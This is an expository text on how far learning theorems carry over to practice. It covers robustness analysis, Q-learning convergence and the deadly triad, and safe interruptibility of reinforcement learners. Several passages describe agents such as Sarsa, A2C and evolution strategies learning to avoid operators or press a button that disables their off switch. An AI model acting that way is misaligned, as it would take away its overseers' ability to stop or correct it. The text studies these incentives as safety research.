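Orzack and Sober (1993) argued in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that robustness is not evidence of truth. If theorists know that at least one of their models is true, they can conclude that anything all the models imply is also true. But if they know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, they can conclude nothing about the world from the models' agreement, since false models can share a false result. Theorists who use robustness analysis are almost always working with models they know to be false.

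In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins stood by his claim that an inference is more reliable when several models support it. But he denied that he had meant robustness to replace observation, which scientists need both to choose the shared assumption and to test what follows from it. Weisberg accepted that Orzack and Sober's argument works for an arbitrary set of models. He replied that a robust theorem is only a conditional statement, which scientists have a separate reason to believe because equations of this type have described populations well in the past. To apply the theorem to a particular sea, scientists must still show that the structure is present there and that nothing else interferes. Both replies defend robustness analysis by relying on observation for much of the evidence, so they concede a good deal to Orzack and Sober.

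The observations can be ambiguous too. *Impact of demersal fishery and evidence of the Volterra principle* (Legović 2008) compares surveys of the Adriatic from 1948–49 and 1996–98. After 50 years of fishing, sharks and rays had declined, bony fish had become more common relative to them, and several species of bony fish had increased in absolute numbers. This fits the Volterra principle, since many sharks and rays eat bony fish. But sharks and rays also breed slowly, so heavy fishing could have reduced their share even if they ate something else.

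Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that the models in a robustness analysis usually share assumptions that nobody has varied or tested. For instance, every model in the table assumes that predators don't get in one another's way when they hunt. Räz's general model assumes this too, and he left open whether the principle holds without it. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* lists Odenbaugh and Alexandrova among the philosophers who deny that robustness can confirm anything.

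Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni had given a more favorable account in 2010, based on models in economics. Economists often adopt an assumption only because it makes the mathematics manageable. If a result survives when they replace it with a different one, the result is less likely to be a product of that assumption. This works only if the replacements are independent, meaning that an error caused by one is no reason to expect the same error from another. Such tests support the link between the economic mechanism and the result, but economists still need separate evidence that the mechanism exists. By this standard, showing that a safety result holds in ten neural networks that differ only in size is much weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be, because the same training method could be responsible for all ten results.

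Räz also points out that models can agree by coincidence, even if their assumptions are varied carefully. The thirteenth digits of π and e, counting from the first digit, are both 9, but nobody knows of a common reason. Similarly, one model may give a result without the first false assumption, and another may give it without the second, for unrelated reasons. It may be that no model explains the result while avoiding both assumptions. Suppose that one proof covers an agent that uses a table and has limited exploration, and another covers an agent that uses a neural network and has unlimited exploration. An engineer can't combine the two proofs to cover a network with limited exploration.

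Jonah Schupbach proposed a test for which variations are worth making. He argued that a new model or experiment adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the result. One of his examples is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in water. Robert Brown first saw it in particles from pollen in 1827, and one possible explanation was that the particles were alive. Brown ruled this out by showing that powdered rock jiggled too, which testing pollen from a hundred more plants could not have done.

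The same reasoning applies to a safety theorem about a learner with a table. Suppose an engineer thinks the result is equally likely to depend on the update rule alone or on both the rule and the table. Testing a neural network helps distinguish these explanations, but testing a larger table doesn't, because the result should appear there in either case. If the result has a 90 percent chance of appearing in the network when only the rule matters and a 10 percent chance when the table matters too, then seeing it there raises the probability of the first explanation from 50 to 90 percent.

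Schupbach's account seems the most useful for safety theorems. It answers part of Orzack and Sober's objection, since a false model can still rule out an explanation. It also shows why Odenbaugh and Alexandrova were right to worry about shared assumptions, because any assumption that nobody has varied remains a possible explanation of the result. Ecologists can rarely poison a whole sea to test a model, but engineers can train the network the theorem is supposed to cover and watch what it does.

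### Four questions about a safety theorem

These arguments, together with the earlier ones about limits, suggest four questions to ask before applying a safety theorem to a practical system.

1. Which assumptions does the proof use? The way to find out is to go through the proof and note where each one enters. In Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, for example, unlimited exploration ensures that the learner's values converge at all, while the off-policy rule keeps the interruptions out of them.

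2. Does the property appear before the limit, and how fast? The best answer is a bound that gives a useful number for a training run of realistic length. Without one, an engineer has to measure whether the unwanted behavior becomes rarer as training goes on.

3. Which assumptions can be weakened without losing it? A more general theorem is the strongest evidence, like Räz's for the Volterra principle or the later theorems on power-seeking that no longer require the agent to be optimal. Separate results that each weaken one assumption are worth less, because a practical system usually breaks several at once.

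4. Has anyone tested it on the implementation, in a way that could have failed? If no nurse ever tries to stop the hospital robot during a test, the robot will pass whatever it has learned. A better test interrupts it often, in places where dodging the nurse would earn more reward, and puts a second robot that learns by Sarsa through the same trial. If the Sarsa robot learns to dodge and the Q-learning robot doesn't, the off-policy rule is probably the reason. If neither dodges, the test may simply have been too easy.

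## Convergence of Q-learning from tables to neural networks

Theorems about how a Q-learner responds to an off switch build on an older theorem from *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992), which proved that the learner's values converge to the correct ones if it stores them in a table. The proof does not work for a neural network, and a very small example shows where it fails. Yet Q-learning with neural networks often works, so it is a good first test of when a result still holds although its assumptions are not met.

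The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and actions and with bounded rewards. Let α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on be the learning rates, each between 0 and 1, that the learner uses on its successive visits to one pair of state and action. Suppose that for every pair

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Then, with probability 1, every entry in the table converges to Q*(s, a), its correct value under the best policy.

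Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that the first condition forces the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, because finitely many rates of at most 1 cannot add up to infinity. Watkins and Dayan granted that this is a strong requirement, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less when outcomes are random. The order of the experience doesn't matter, and one step need not begin where the last one ended, so the theorem also covers a learner that trains on old logs.

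### Why a table's values converge

Watkins and Dayan proved the theorem with an imaginary card game. Each card records one step of the learner's experience, and the player simulates the environment by dealing from the top of the deck and replaying some of the cards. The learner's current values are exactly the optimal values for this game, and the game comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows. This argument is specific to Q-learning. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, soon gave more general proofs, which make it easier to see what the table contributes.

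These proofs start from the Bellman operator, which recomputes every value from the values of the states that come next:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the average reward. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. The operator leaves only the correct values Q* unchanged.

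Suppose no entry in the table is wrong by more than 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of the best-looking action in any next state is then also wrong by at most 10, and so is an average of such values. The operator multiplies this average by 0.9 and adds a reward that contains no error, so each recomputed entry is wrong by at most 9. A second round lowers this limit to 8.1, and after 44 rounds it is below 0.1. Mathematicians call an operator that shrinks errors this way a contraction.

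A Q-learner can't apply the operator exactly, because it doesn't know the probabilities. It sees one reward and one next state at a time, and each is a noisy sample of the average it needs. The conditions on the learning rates ensure that this noise averages out. Take a learner that estimates a single fixed number from observations with a typical error of 1:

- With rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the estimate is the plain average of the observations and the starting value. Its typical error after 10,000 visits is about 0.01.
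- With a constant rate of 0.1, the latest observation always counts for a tenth of the estimate, and the typical error never falls below about 0.23. The squares of these rates add up to infinity.
- With rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the learner stops learning too soon, and 29 percent of its initial error remains forever. These rates add up to only 1.

Tsitsiklis's proof combines the two parts. Once every error is below some bound D, each update moves an entry toward a number within γD of its true value, apart from noise that averages out. Every error therefore eventually falls below a bound only slightly larger than γD and stays there. Repeating the argument with each new bound shows that the errors converge to zero.

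The table matters because progress on one entry never undoes progress on another. Tsitsiklis also noted that the operator is certain to shrink only the largest error and may increase other measures, such as the sum of squared errors, which is the kind of measure that neural network training reduces.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, proved a finite-time bound for Q-learning with a table. The expected square of the largest error in the table falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of steps, even when the learner's exploration depends on its current values. The theorem guarantees that suitable constants exist but doesn't give their values, so an engineer can't use it to calculate how long a particular robot must train.

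Zhang has since verified the convergence of Q-learning in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof (*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, 2025). Proofs in this field are easy to get wrong, and Zhang cites a 2012 paper on off-policy learning that passed peer review with a major result that was entirely false. The project took roughly 10,000 lines of code, a tenth of them for one formula about conditional expectations that a human reader would accept immediately.

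The theorem that Zhang checked is narrower than Watkins and Dayan's in some ways. The learner follows a fixed policy, which must be able to reach any state-action pair from any other without falling into a rigid cycle. The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, where ν lies between 2/3 and 1, a range that Zhang attributes to the method of proof. A robot normally changes its policy as it learns, and Zhang expects that extending the work to that case, to Sarsa or to policy-gradient methods would require major additions. The check rules out a mistake in the reasoning, but the theorem covers only Q-learning that stores its values in a table.

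### How shared weights break the proof

Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table. The simplest example comes from a 1997 paper by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to introduce the problem. The example has two states, and the first leads to the second. Every reward is zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The learner has a single weight w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. There is only one action, so the maximum in the Q-learning rule has no effect.

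If the learner updates only the first state, the rule becomes

w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w) = w × [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates and keeps growing.

The first update shows which step of the proof fails. The values start at 1 and 2, so the largest error is 2. The new estimate for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is within 0.9 times the largest error, as the contraction argument requires. The learner moves the first state's value a tenth of the way to this estimate, from 1 to 1.08. It does this by raising w, which also raises the second state's value from 2 to 2.16. The contraction still holds, but the largest error grows because the two states share a weight.

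If the learner uses a table and still updates only the first state, the second state's value stays at 2 and the first state's value settles at 1.8. Both values are wrong because the learner skips the second state, and the theorem requires visits to both. Neither value grows, though, and both would go to zero if the learner updated both states. The model that uses w is flexible enough to represent the correct values, since w = 0 gives both exactly.

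Whether w grows or shrinks depends on how often the learner updates each state. Suppose that the second state leads back to itself. An update there multiplies w by 0.96, so one update of each state multiplies it by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037, and w still grows. With two updates of the second state for each update of the first, the factor is about 0.995, and w shrinks toward zero. An agent moving through this environment would spend most of its time in the second state, so w would shrink if the agent learned from its steps as they came. An off-policy learner may get its data in very different proportions, so w could still grow.

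Leemon Baird had published a larger example in 1995, in which the learner updates all the states equally often and its weights still grow without limit. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, named the cause the deadly triad. It is the combination of function approximation, off-policy learning and bootstrapping (updating one estimate from another).

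Removing any one of the three helps. Without function approximation, the learner stores its values in a table. Without bootstrapping, it learns from the rewards it collects, and these don't rise when its estimates do. On-policy learning guarantees convergence when the values are weighted sums of fixed features and the learner is only evaluating a fixed policy, a result Zhang also verified in Lean. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks in general. In any case, the hospital engineer can't switch to on-policy learning without giving up the property that keeps interruptions out of the robot's values.

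### What deep Q-networks do

Engineers made progress with neural networks long before they had a theorem to replace the one for tables. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trace much of that progress to an algorithm Riedmiller published in 2005. Earlier programs adjusted the network after every step. Riedmiller's algorithm computed estimates for all its stored experience at once, trained a network to match those fixed estimates, and only then computed new ones. Lange and colleagues consider this the main reason for its stability. The algorithm still needed careful tuning, and it produced a sequence of policies that varied in quality, so users had to pick out the good ones by hand.

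In 2013, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which applied similar ideas to Atari games. DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The 2015 version added a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the values of next states. DQN updates this copy only occasionally, so the target stays fixed while the network learns to match it.

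Neither device removes the deadly triad. The replay buffer makes learning more off-policy, because the stored steps come from older policies. The target network slows divergence in the two-state example but doesn't prevent it. If the program refreshes the copy every 100 updates, w has time to approach 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times its old value before the target moves, so it grows about 1.8-fold per 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold.

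Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each. They varied each part of the triad. To reduce bootstrapping, they had the learner count three or ten steps of real reward before relying on an estimate. They varied the function approximation by using four network sizes. They made learning more off-policy by replaying surprising steps more often.

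The program clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. The researchers treated any estimate beyond 100 in either direction as a failure, which they called soft divergence. This test is lenient because realistic values in these games are usually far below 100, so an estimate of 90 could be badly inflated and still not count.

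No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61 percent of runs with the plain Q-learning target. These runs used a replay buffer but no target network. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by giving the learner a second adjustable number. The values at first seemed to diverge, then converged to zero.

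Part of the inflation arose separately, because Q-learning takes the maximum over several estimates, and the highest estimate is often too high by chance. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and taking the action's value from another. A variant that corrected the bias but still took its values from the network being trained had soft divergence in 33 percent of runs. The versions that took their values from a target network were the most stable. One of these, standard double Q-learning, also corrects the bias and had soft divergence in about 10 percent of runs.

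The other settings mostly had the effects that theory suggests. For plain Q-learning, using ten steps of real reward instead of one cut soft divergence from 94 to 21 percent of runs. Replaying surprising steps more often raised it from 52 to 77 percent, and from 2 to 23 percent with double Q-learning. But larger networks were less stable with plain Q-learning, with soft divergence in 67 percent of runs compared with 53 percent for small networks. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a very flexible network might behave more like a table. The result counts against the idea that the table's guarantee gradually returns as networks grow.

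Runs with inflated values generally performed worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 still did reasonably well, apparently because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The best runs used the larger networks, even though these were more prone to inflation.

These experiments are a good test of the deadly triad because they could easily have shown unlimited divergence and didn't. They also show that the problem is real, since rates rose and fell with the factors identified in the theory. But they covered only one family of games, with clipped rewards and networks that are small by present standards. Lange and colleagues trained a learner to balance a physical pole on a moving cart. With a discount factor of 0.98, it needed none of the older techniques for preventing divergence. They report that it would have needed at least one with a factor of 1.

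### Guarantees with new assumptions

Theorists have recovered parts of the guarantee, mostly for linear Q-learning, in which each value is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the two-state example. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, obtained convergence by limiting the weights and adding a penalty for large ones. The penalty changes the values the learner settles on. In the two-state example, a penalty of strength η changes the factor from 1.08 to 1 + 0.1 × (0.8 − η), which is below 1 when η exceeds 0.8. The penalty does no harm in that example only because the correct weight is zero.

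Liu and colleagues kept the algorithm unchanged but restricted how the learner explores. The learner must usually prefer the actions with the highest estimates, choose at random a small fraction of the time, and adjust its preferences smoothly as the weights change. Under these conditions, the weights of a linear Q-learner stay bounded on average, which strengthens an earlier result by Sean Meyn. This doesn't contradict the two-state example, because there someone outside the learner decides which states it updates. But the guarantee is much weaker than the one for a table, since the weights may never converge and the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be good.

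*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives conditions under which a target network does produce exact convergence. Roughly, if completely refitting the weights to a frozen target always brings them closer to a solution, then refreshing the target rarely enough will also make the learner converge. The two-state example fails this condition because, even if both states count equally, each complete refit multiplies w by 6γ/5, which is again 1.08 when γ is 0.9. When the condition holds, the learner finds the best solution this method can reach with its features, which may differ from the true values. Lee still describes the theory of target networks as incomplete.

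For DQN, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 theorem in which the error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of steps in the replay buffer. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much experience. The main assumption is realizability, which means here that some setting of the network's weights gives exactly the true values. Realizability alone can't guarantee convergence, since the two-state learner satisfies it with w = 0 and still diverges. Nobody can check whether it holds for a robot's camera images, because the true values are unknown.

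The most practical of these results concerns layer normalization, a common neural network component that rescales a layer's outputs for each input. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses it to build PQN, a version of deep Q-learning that has no target network or large replay buffer and instead learns from many copies of the environment running in parallel.

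The two-state example suggests why normalization helps. The weight w grows because the second state's feature is twice as large as the first's, so raising the first state's value raises the second's by twice as much. If both features had size 1, each update would multiply w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.99, and w would shrink. With a single feature, this would make the two states indistinguishable, but the outputs of a layer with hundreds of them can form different patterns for different states even when their overall size is fixed.

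Gallici and colleagues identified two sources of instability, off-policy data and the curvature of the network. Curvature here means how much the effect of changing the weights varies as the weights change. They proved that the curvature term becomes negligible in a wide enough network with layer normalization. The off-policy term stays below a fixed limit wherever the data come from, and a modest penalty on the weights can cancel it. The average update then always points toward a stable solution. They note that this solution need not equal the true values.

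PQN departs from this theorem's assumptions in several ways. *Hadamax Encoding*, a later paper that builds on PQN, describes PQN's activation functions, the simple functions that a network applies to each layer's outputs.

| Assumption of the theorem | PQN in the Atari experiments |
|---|---|
| A penalty on the size of the weights | No penalty |
| Smooth activation functions | ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero |
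| A network wider than some finite threshold | An ordinary network, with the threshold unknown |
| Data from one unchanging distribution | A policy that changes and explores less as training goes on |
| Targets that use one step of real reward | Targets that blend one step with many |

*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) and Gallici and colleagues both credit normalization with stabilizing the training, and the experiments support them. On Baird's counterexample, normalization and the penalty together kept the values stable, with normalization contributing most of the stability. Gallici and colleagues then tested PQN on 79 tasks, including the 57 Atari games, and needed the penalty in none of them. PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of the Atari games. It also matched the median score of Rainbow, a more complex successor to DQN, in about a fiftieth of the training time.

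The theorem helped identify a useful component even though PQN doesn't meet its conditions. Removing that component in a separate test on ten Atari games made performance clearly worse. But the evidence that PQN is stable in practice comes from the 79 tasks. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes Q-learning with function approximation as "not yet fully understood theoretically". Gallici and colleagues note that the policy-gradient method PPO has no convergence proof for neural networks either.

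### Behavior that outlives its proof

Q-learning can therefore produce useful behavior even where the convergence proof doesn't apply. The two-state example refutes any general claim that Q-learning converges with shared weights, but it doesn't show that a particular network will fail. Thousands of successful Atari runs don't prove convergence for neural networks, but they do support a prediction about similar networks on similar tasks. That prediction gets weaker as the task changes.

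This limits how far a safety argument can rely on convergence. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that a Q-learner ends up ignoring interference with its actions, and convergence is one step in the proof. For a neural network, an engineer has to replace that step with measurements. The available ones are mostly game scores and the size of the largest Q-value, which don't show what a robot has learned about its off switch.

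## Off switches and learners that ignore interruptions

An off switch can distort what a robot learns even when the engineer has chosen the right rewards. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that could reach its own switch might learn to disable it instead.

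### Interruptions as an imposed policy

A learner that maximizes reward will normally take into account events in its environment, including rain and an operator physically intervening. Orseau and Armstrong therefore moved the interruption into the robot's software. When the operator sends a signal, the software replaces the robot's actions for a while, and the learning rule processes the replacements as if the robot had chosen them.

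They describe an interruption with an initiation function I, an interruption policy and a probability θ. The initiation function gives the chance that an interruption is called for after a history h, for instance because a nurse has pressed the switch or the robot has come close to a stairwell. The interruption policy determines what the robot then does, such as stopping or backing away. θ is the probability that the robot complies. If π is the policy the robot would follow on its own, it actually follows

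INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + [1 − θ I(h)] π(a | h)

When I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the robot obeys the switch nine times in ten and otherwise does what it would have done without the interruption. θ is a setting in the robot's program and is unrelated to how often nurses press the switch.

A learner is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which the learner's own policy π still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, even though the operator interrupts it throughout training. In the strong version of the definition, the shortfall in expected reward goes to zero. In the weak version, only the shortfall's average over time goes to zero, so the learner may lapse occasionally. For example, a learner that lapsed at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would satisfy the weak version, with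 1,000 lapses in its first million steps.

The definition covers how interruptions affect what the robot learns, but it doesn't require the robot to protect its off switch. If the quickest route to a patient crosses the switch's cable, a robot following the best policy for a world without interruptions may well drive over it.

### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong use a small environment to show why a learner that maximizes the reward it actually receives is not safely interruptible. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but the operator can interrupt and force the agent to take b, which earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.5.

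Without interruptions, action a is the better choice. An agent that always takes a collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. An agent that stays in the first state and always takes b collects 0.9 times as much, or 1.8.

Now suppose the agent complies with interruptions at least half the time. If it takes a, it earns 1 at once. Its next reward is worth at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and everything after that is worth at most 0.5. The total is at most 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 it gets by taking b forever. The agent therefore does better by taking b, which keeps it out of the state where the operator can stop it.

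Sarsa learns this avoidance, because the forced b in the second state lowers the value of going there. Q-learning's values for the first state still converge to 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, the same as without interruptions. The proof requires only the usual convergence conditions and exploration that declines toward zero but never stops.

The two actions differ in value by 0.1, so a Q-learner is certain to choose correctly only once each estimate is within 0.05 of its final value. A neural network with larger errors might stay in the first state and look as though it had learned to avoid the operator.

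Sarsa is easy to repair. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action for its update from the learner's own policy, even when the operator overrides that policy. In the earlier numerical example, if a nurse forced the worse action, Safe Sarsa would normally get Q-learning's 0.73 instead of Sarsa's 0.55. It still learns from the policy's own random moves, but as these die out, its values converge to the correct ones.

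### The schedule for exploring and complying

Interruptions can also prevent a learner from exploring enough to learn. If a nurse halts the robot every time it enters the east corridor, it never discovers what is at the far end, and its values for the corridor never converge. The robot must therefore sometimes ignore the switch. But for the switch to become reliable, θ, the probability that the robot obeys it, must also rise to 1. Over the same period, the robot's random exploration must fade to zero so that it can settle on the best policy.

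One schedule that satisfies these requirements depends on n, the number of visits to a state. The robot explores with probability c/√n and complies with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants no greater than 1. If both constants are 1, the robot has a 10 percent chance of exploring and a 10 percent chance of ignoring the switch after 100 visits. After 10,000 visits, each chance is 1 percent. If the nurse always presses the switch in this state, the robot makes a random move only when it ignores the switch and explores on the same visit, which has a probability of 1/n. These probabilities add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the robot tries every action infinitely often.

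But the sum grows very slowly. After a million visits, the robot has made about 14 free random moves in this state. If it has four actions, that is an average of between three and four tries of each. Trying each action ten times this way would take about 10¹⁷ visits.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the schedule is so slow because it allows for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. If a nurse rarely presses the switch, exploration could fade much faster. The switch is least reliable at the beginning, when the robot knows least, and this is a harder problem for the hospital. With c′ at 1, the robot ignores the switch on its first visit to every state. Lowering c′ to 0.01 makes it comply 99 percent of the time from the start, but also makes free random moves 100 times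 rarer in the worst case.

### A universal agent that accepts interruptions

Q-learning needs a finite list of states, so Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether a much more general learner could be safe to interrupt. They did not use AIXI because it explores too little. Orseau had proved in 2013 that AIXI can keep falling short of the best policy, even on average over time. Its performance also depends on its prior.

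They chose an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had described in 2011. It has a list of all deterministic computable environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. When a prediction from that environment turns out wrong, the agent moves further down the list. It sometimes acts at random for a while, and these periods get longer over time.

In the original design, the chance of starting such a period at step t was 1/t. With exploration this rare, θ could have risen no faster than 1 − 1/log(log t), which is only 62 percent after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raised the chance to about 1/√t, so that θ could rise as 1 − 1/log t and reach 93 percent after the same number of steps. They proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

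This result refutes the idea that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeking agent must resist being shut down. But it is little evidence about any agent that someone might build, because the agent in the proof has to find the best policy for arbitrary programs, which no computer can do in general. The proof also sets no limit on how long the agent takes to reach a good environment on its list.

### Rainbow and A2C at the off switch

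*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues including Orseau, tested the prediction on neural networks. In its off-switch task, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route goes through a corridor with an interruption tile. Half the time, the agent gets stuck on this tile until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

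The incentive to press the button is large. Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour via the button takes 11. The direct route earns 43 if nothing happens and −100 if the agent gets stuck, for an average of −28.5. The detour always earns 39.

The team trained two learners, Rainbow (the successor to DQN) and A2C (a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline), each with a small network of two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained each learner for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C's training was unstable. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theorem predicts for Q-learning.

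A2C pressed the button in the same grid, so the task was hard enough that Rainbow could have failed it. Rainbow's setup also violated several of the theorem's assumptions. It used a network, its exploration rate stopped falling at 1 percent, and the chance of an interruption stayed at one half instead of rising to 1. The result is good evidence that the property does not depend on the exact schedule.

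It is weaker evidence about the table. A grid of at most 100 squares with a button that is either pressed or not has at most 200 situations. The network had more than 10,000 weights, so it could come close to storing a separate value for each situation, which a network that steers by camera images cannot do. The published curves also average the 15 remaining runs, so they might not show a single run that behaved differently.

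Rainbow's result depended partly on which action the program recorded. The interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up, which kept it on the same tile. If the program records the move up, the data are accurate, because moving up from that tile never gets the agent anywhere. If it records the move to the left that the network proposed, the data show that moving left fails half the time. A Q-learner then treats the interruption as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the action executed. An engineer could easily get this wrong on a real robot, where one program may choose the movements and another may override them.

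The other detail was the number of real rewards that Rainbow counted before relying on an estimate. Leike and colleagues reduced this from the usual several to one, because the additional rewards depend on what the agent did next, including anything it was forced to do. With one-step returns, the estimate for stepping onto the interruption tile is −1 plus the value of the best move from there. With three-step returns, an agent stuck on the tile receives two more penalties of −1 before that value is added. If this happens half the time, the estimate falls by 1 on average, ignoring discounting, and with ten-step returns it would fall by 4.5.

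This creates a conflict for engineers. Van Hasselt and colleagues had found that ten-step returns make deep Q-learning far more stable, but these returns also let interruptions affect the values the network learns.

Leike and colleagues saw the effect of longer returns in a related task. The agent can collect gold worth 50 and drink whisky worth 5 on the way. After drinking, it moves at random 90 percent of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky, because Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. A version with Sarsa's update rule learned not to drink. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky while still using the Q-learning rule.

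An engineer would want the robot to avoid the whisky. Ignoring forced actions when learning makes a robot safe to interrupt, but it also means the robot doesn't try to avoid damage to its own controls.

### The objective a learner satisfies

Leike and colleagues explained these results by the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt studied environments in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose, whether because of a supervisor, a worn motor or a safety rule. They found that a learner's response depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit, meaning the equation that its final values or policy obey. They also showed that whether a learner is off-policy or on-policy does not predict its response.

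For Q-learning, that equation contains the best next action, not the one executed, so interruptions don't affect it. Whether Sarsa ignores interruptions depends on which next action it uses. If the learner draws the next action from its own policy, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, it converges to the same values as Q-learning. This is essentially Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, and it ignores interruptions although it is on-policy. If the learner uses the executed action, it is Empirical Sarsa, which takes account of later interruptions but not of one at the current step. It therefore avoids places where a supervisor might stop it, but has no incentive to make its current choice look harmless so that the supervisor allows it.

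Evolution strategies do create an incentive to avoid interruptions. These methods try many slightly different policies and favor those that collect more total reward. Selection depends only on that total, so any way of avoiding an interruption that would lower the reward gives a policy an advantage.

Langlois and Everitt ran all four learners on versions of the off-switch and whisky tasks for at least 10 million steps. None of the learners used a neural network.

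| Learner | Type | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Yes | No |

In a third task, a supervisor checks the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act. The learners' behavior again depended on their objectives.

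No learner in the table behaves well in both tasks. Langlois and Everitt explain that an engineer can get both good behaviors from Q-learning by treating the two kinds of event differently. The program should record a nurse's override as the robot's own action, so that the robot ignores it. For a damaged motor, it should record the action the robot intended, so that the robot treats the damage as part of its environment and learns to avoid it. Recording the intended action at the off switch would have spoiled Rainbow's result there.

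In some runs, Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt suspect that the fixed learning rate of 0.1 was responsible. The theorem requires a rate that shrinks with the number of visits, but they used a fixed one because the algorithm was otherwise extremely slow to learn how bad it is to get stuck. This practical shortcut may have made the behavior less reliable, even though the algorithm stored its values in a table.

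### Interruptions that belong to the environment

Richard Möhn tried to observe the effect of interruptions in cart-pole, a standard task in which a learner moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. He interrupted the learner whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. The cart's average position shifted left by about 0.06 with Sarsa and 0.09 with Q-learning. If Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't, it should have shifted only with Sarsa.

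Möhn's interruptions ended the episode, so this is not a counterexample to the theorem. To a learner, the end of an episode is an event in the environment that stops further reward, and a Q-learner is right to avoid it. Möhn listed the theorem's own scheme, with an imposed policy and a rising θ, as future work. He also considered his results inconclusive. The measurements took a long time to settle, and Q-learning's were fairly stable for 6 million steps before changing again.

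Switching off a real robot can resemble Möhn's experiment. If a nurse cuts the power and wheels the robot back to its charger, the robot's log may jump from the corridor to the charger, or it may stop. Q-learning then gives no protection unless the engineer arranges the training data so that the interruption appears as a series of the robot's own actions.

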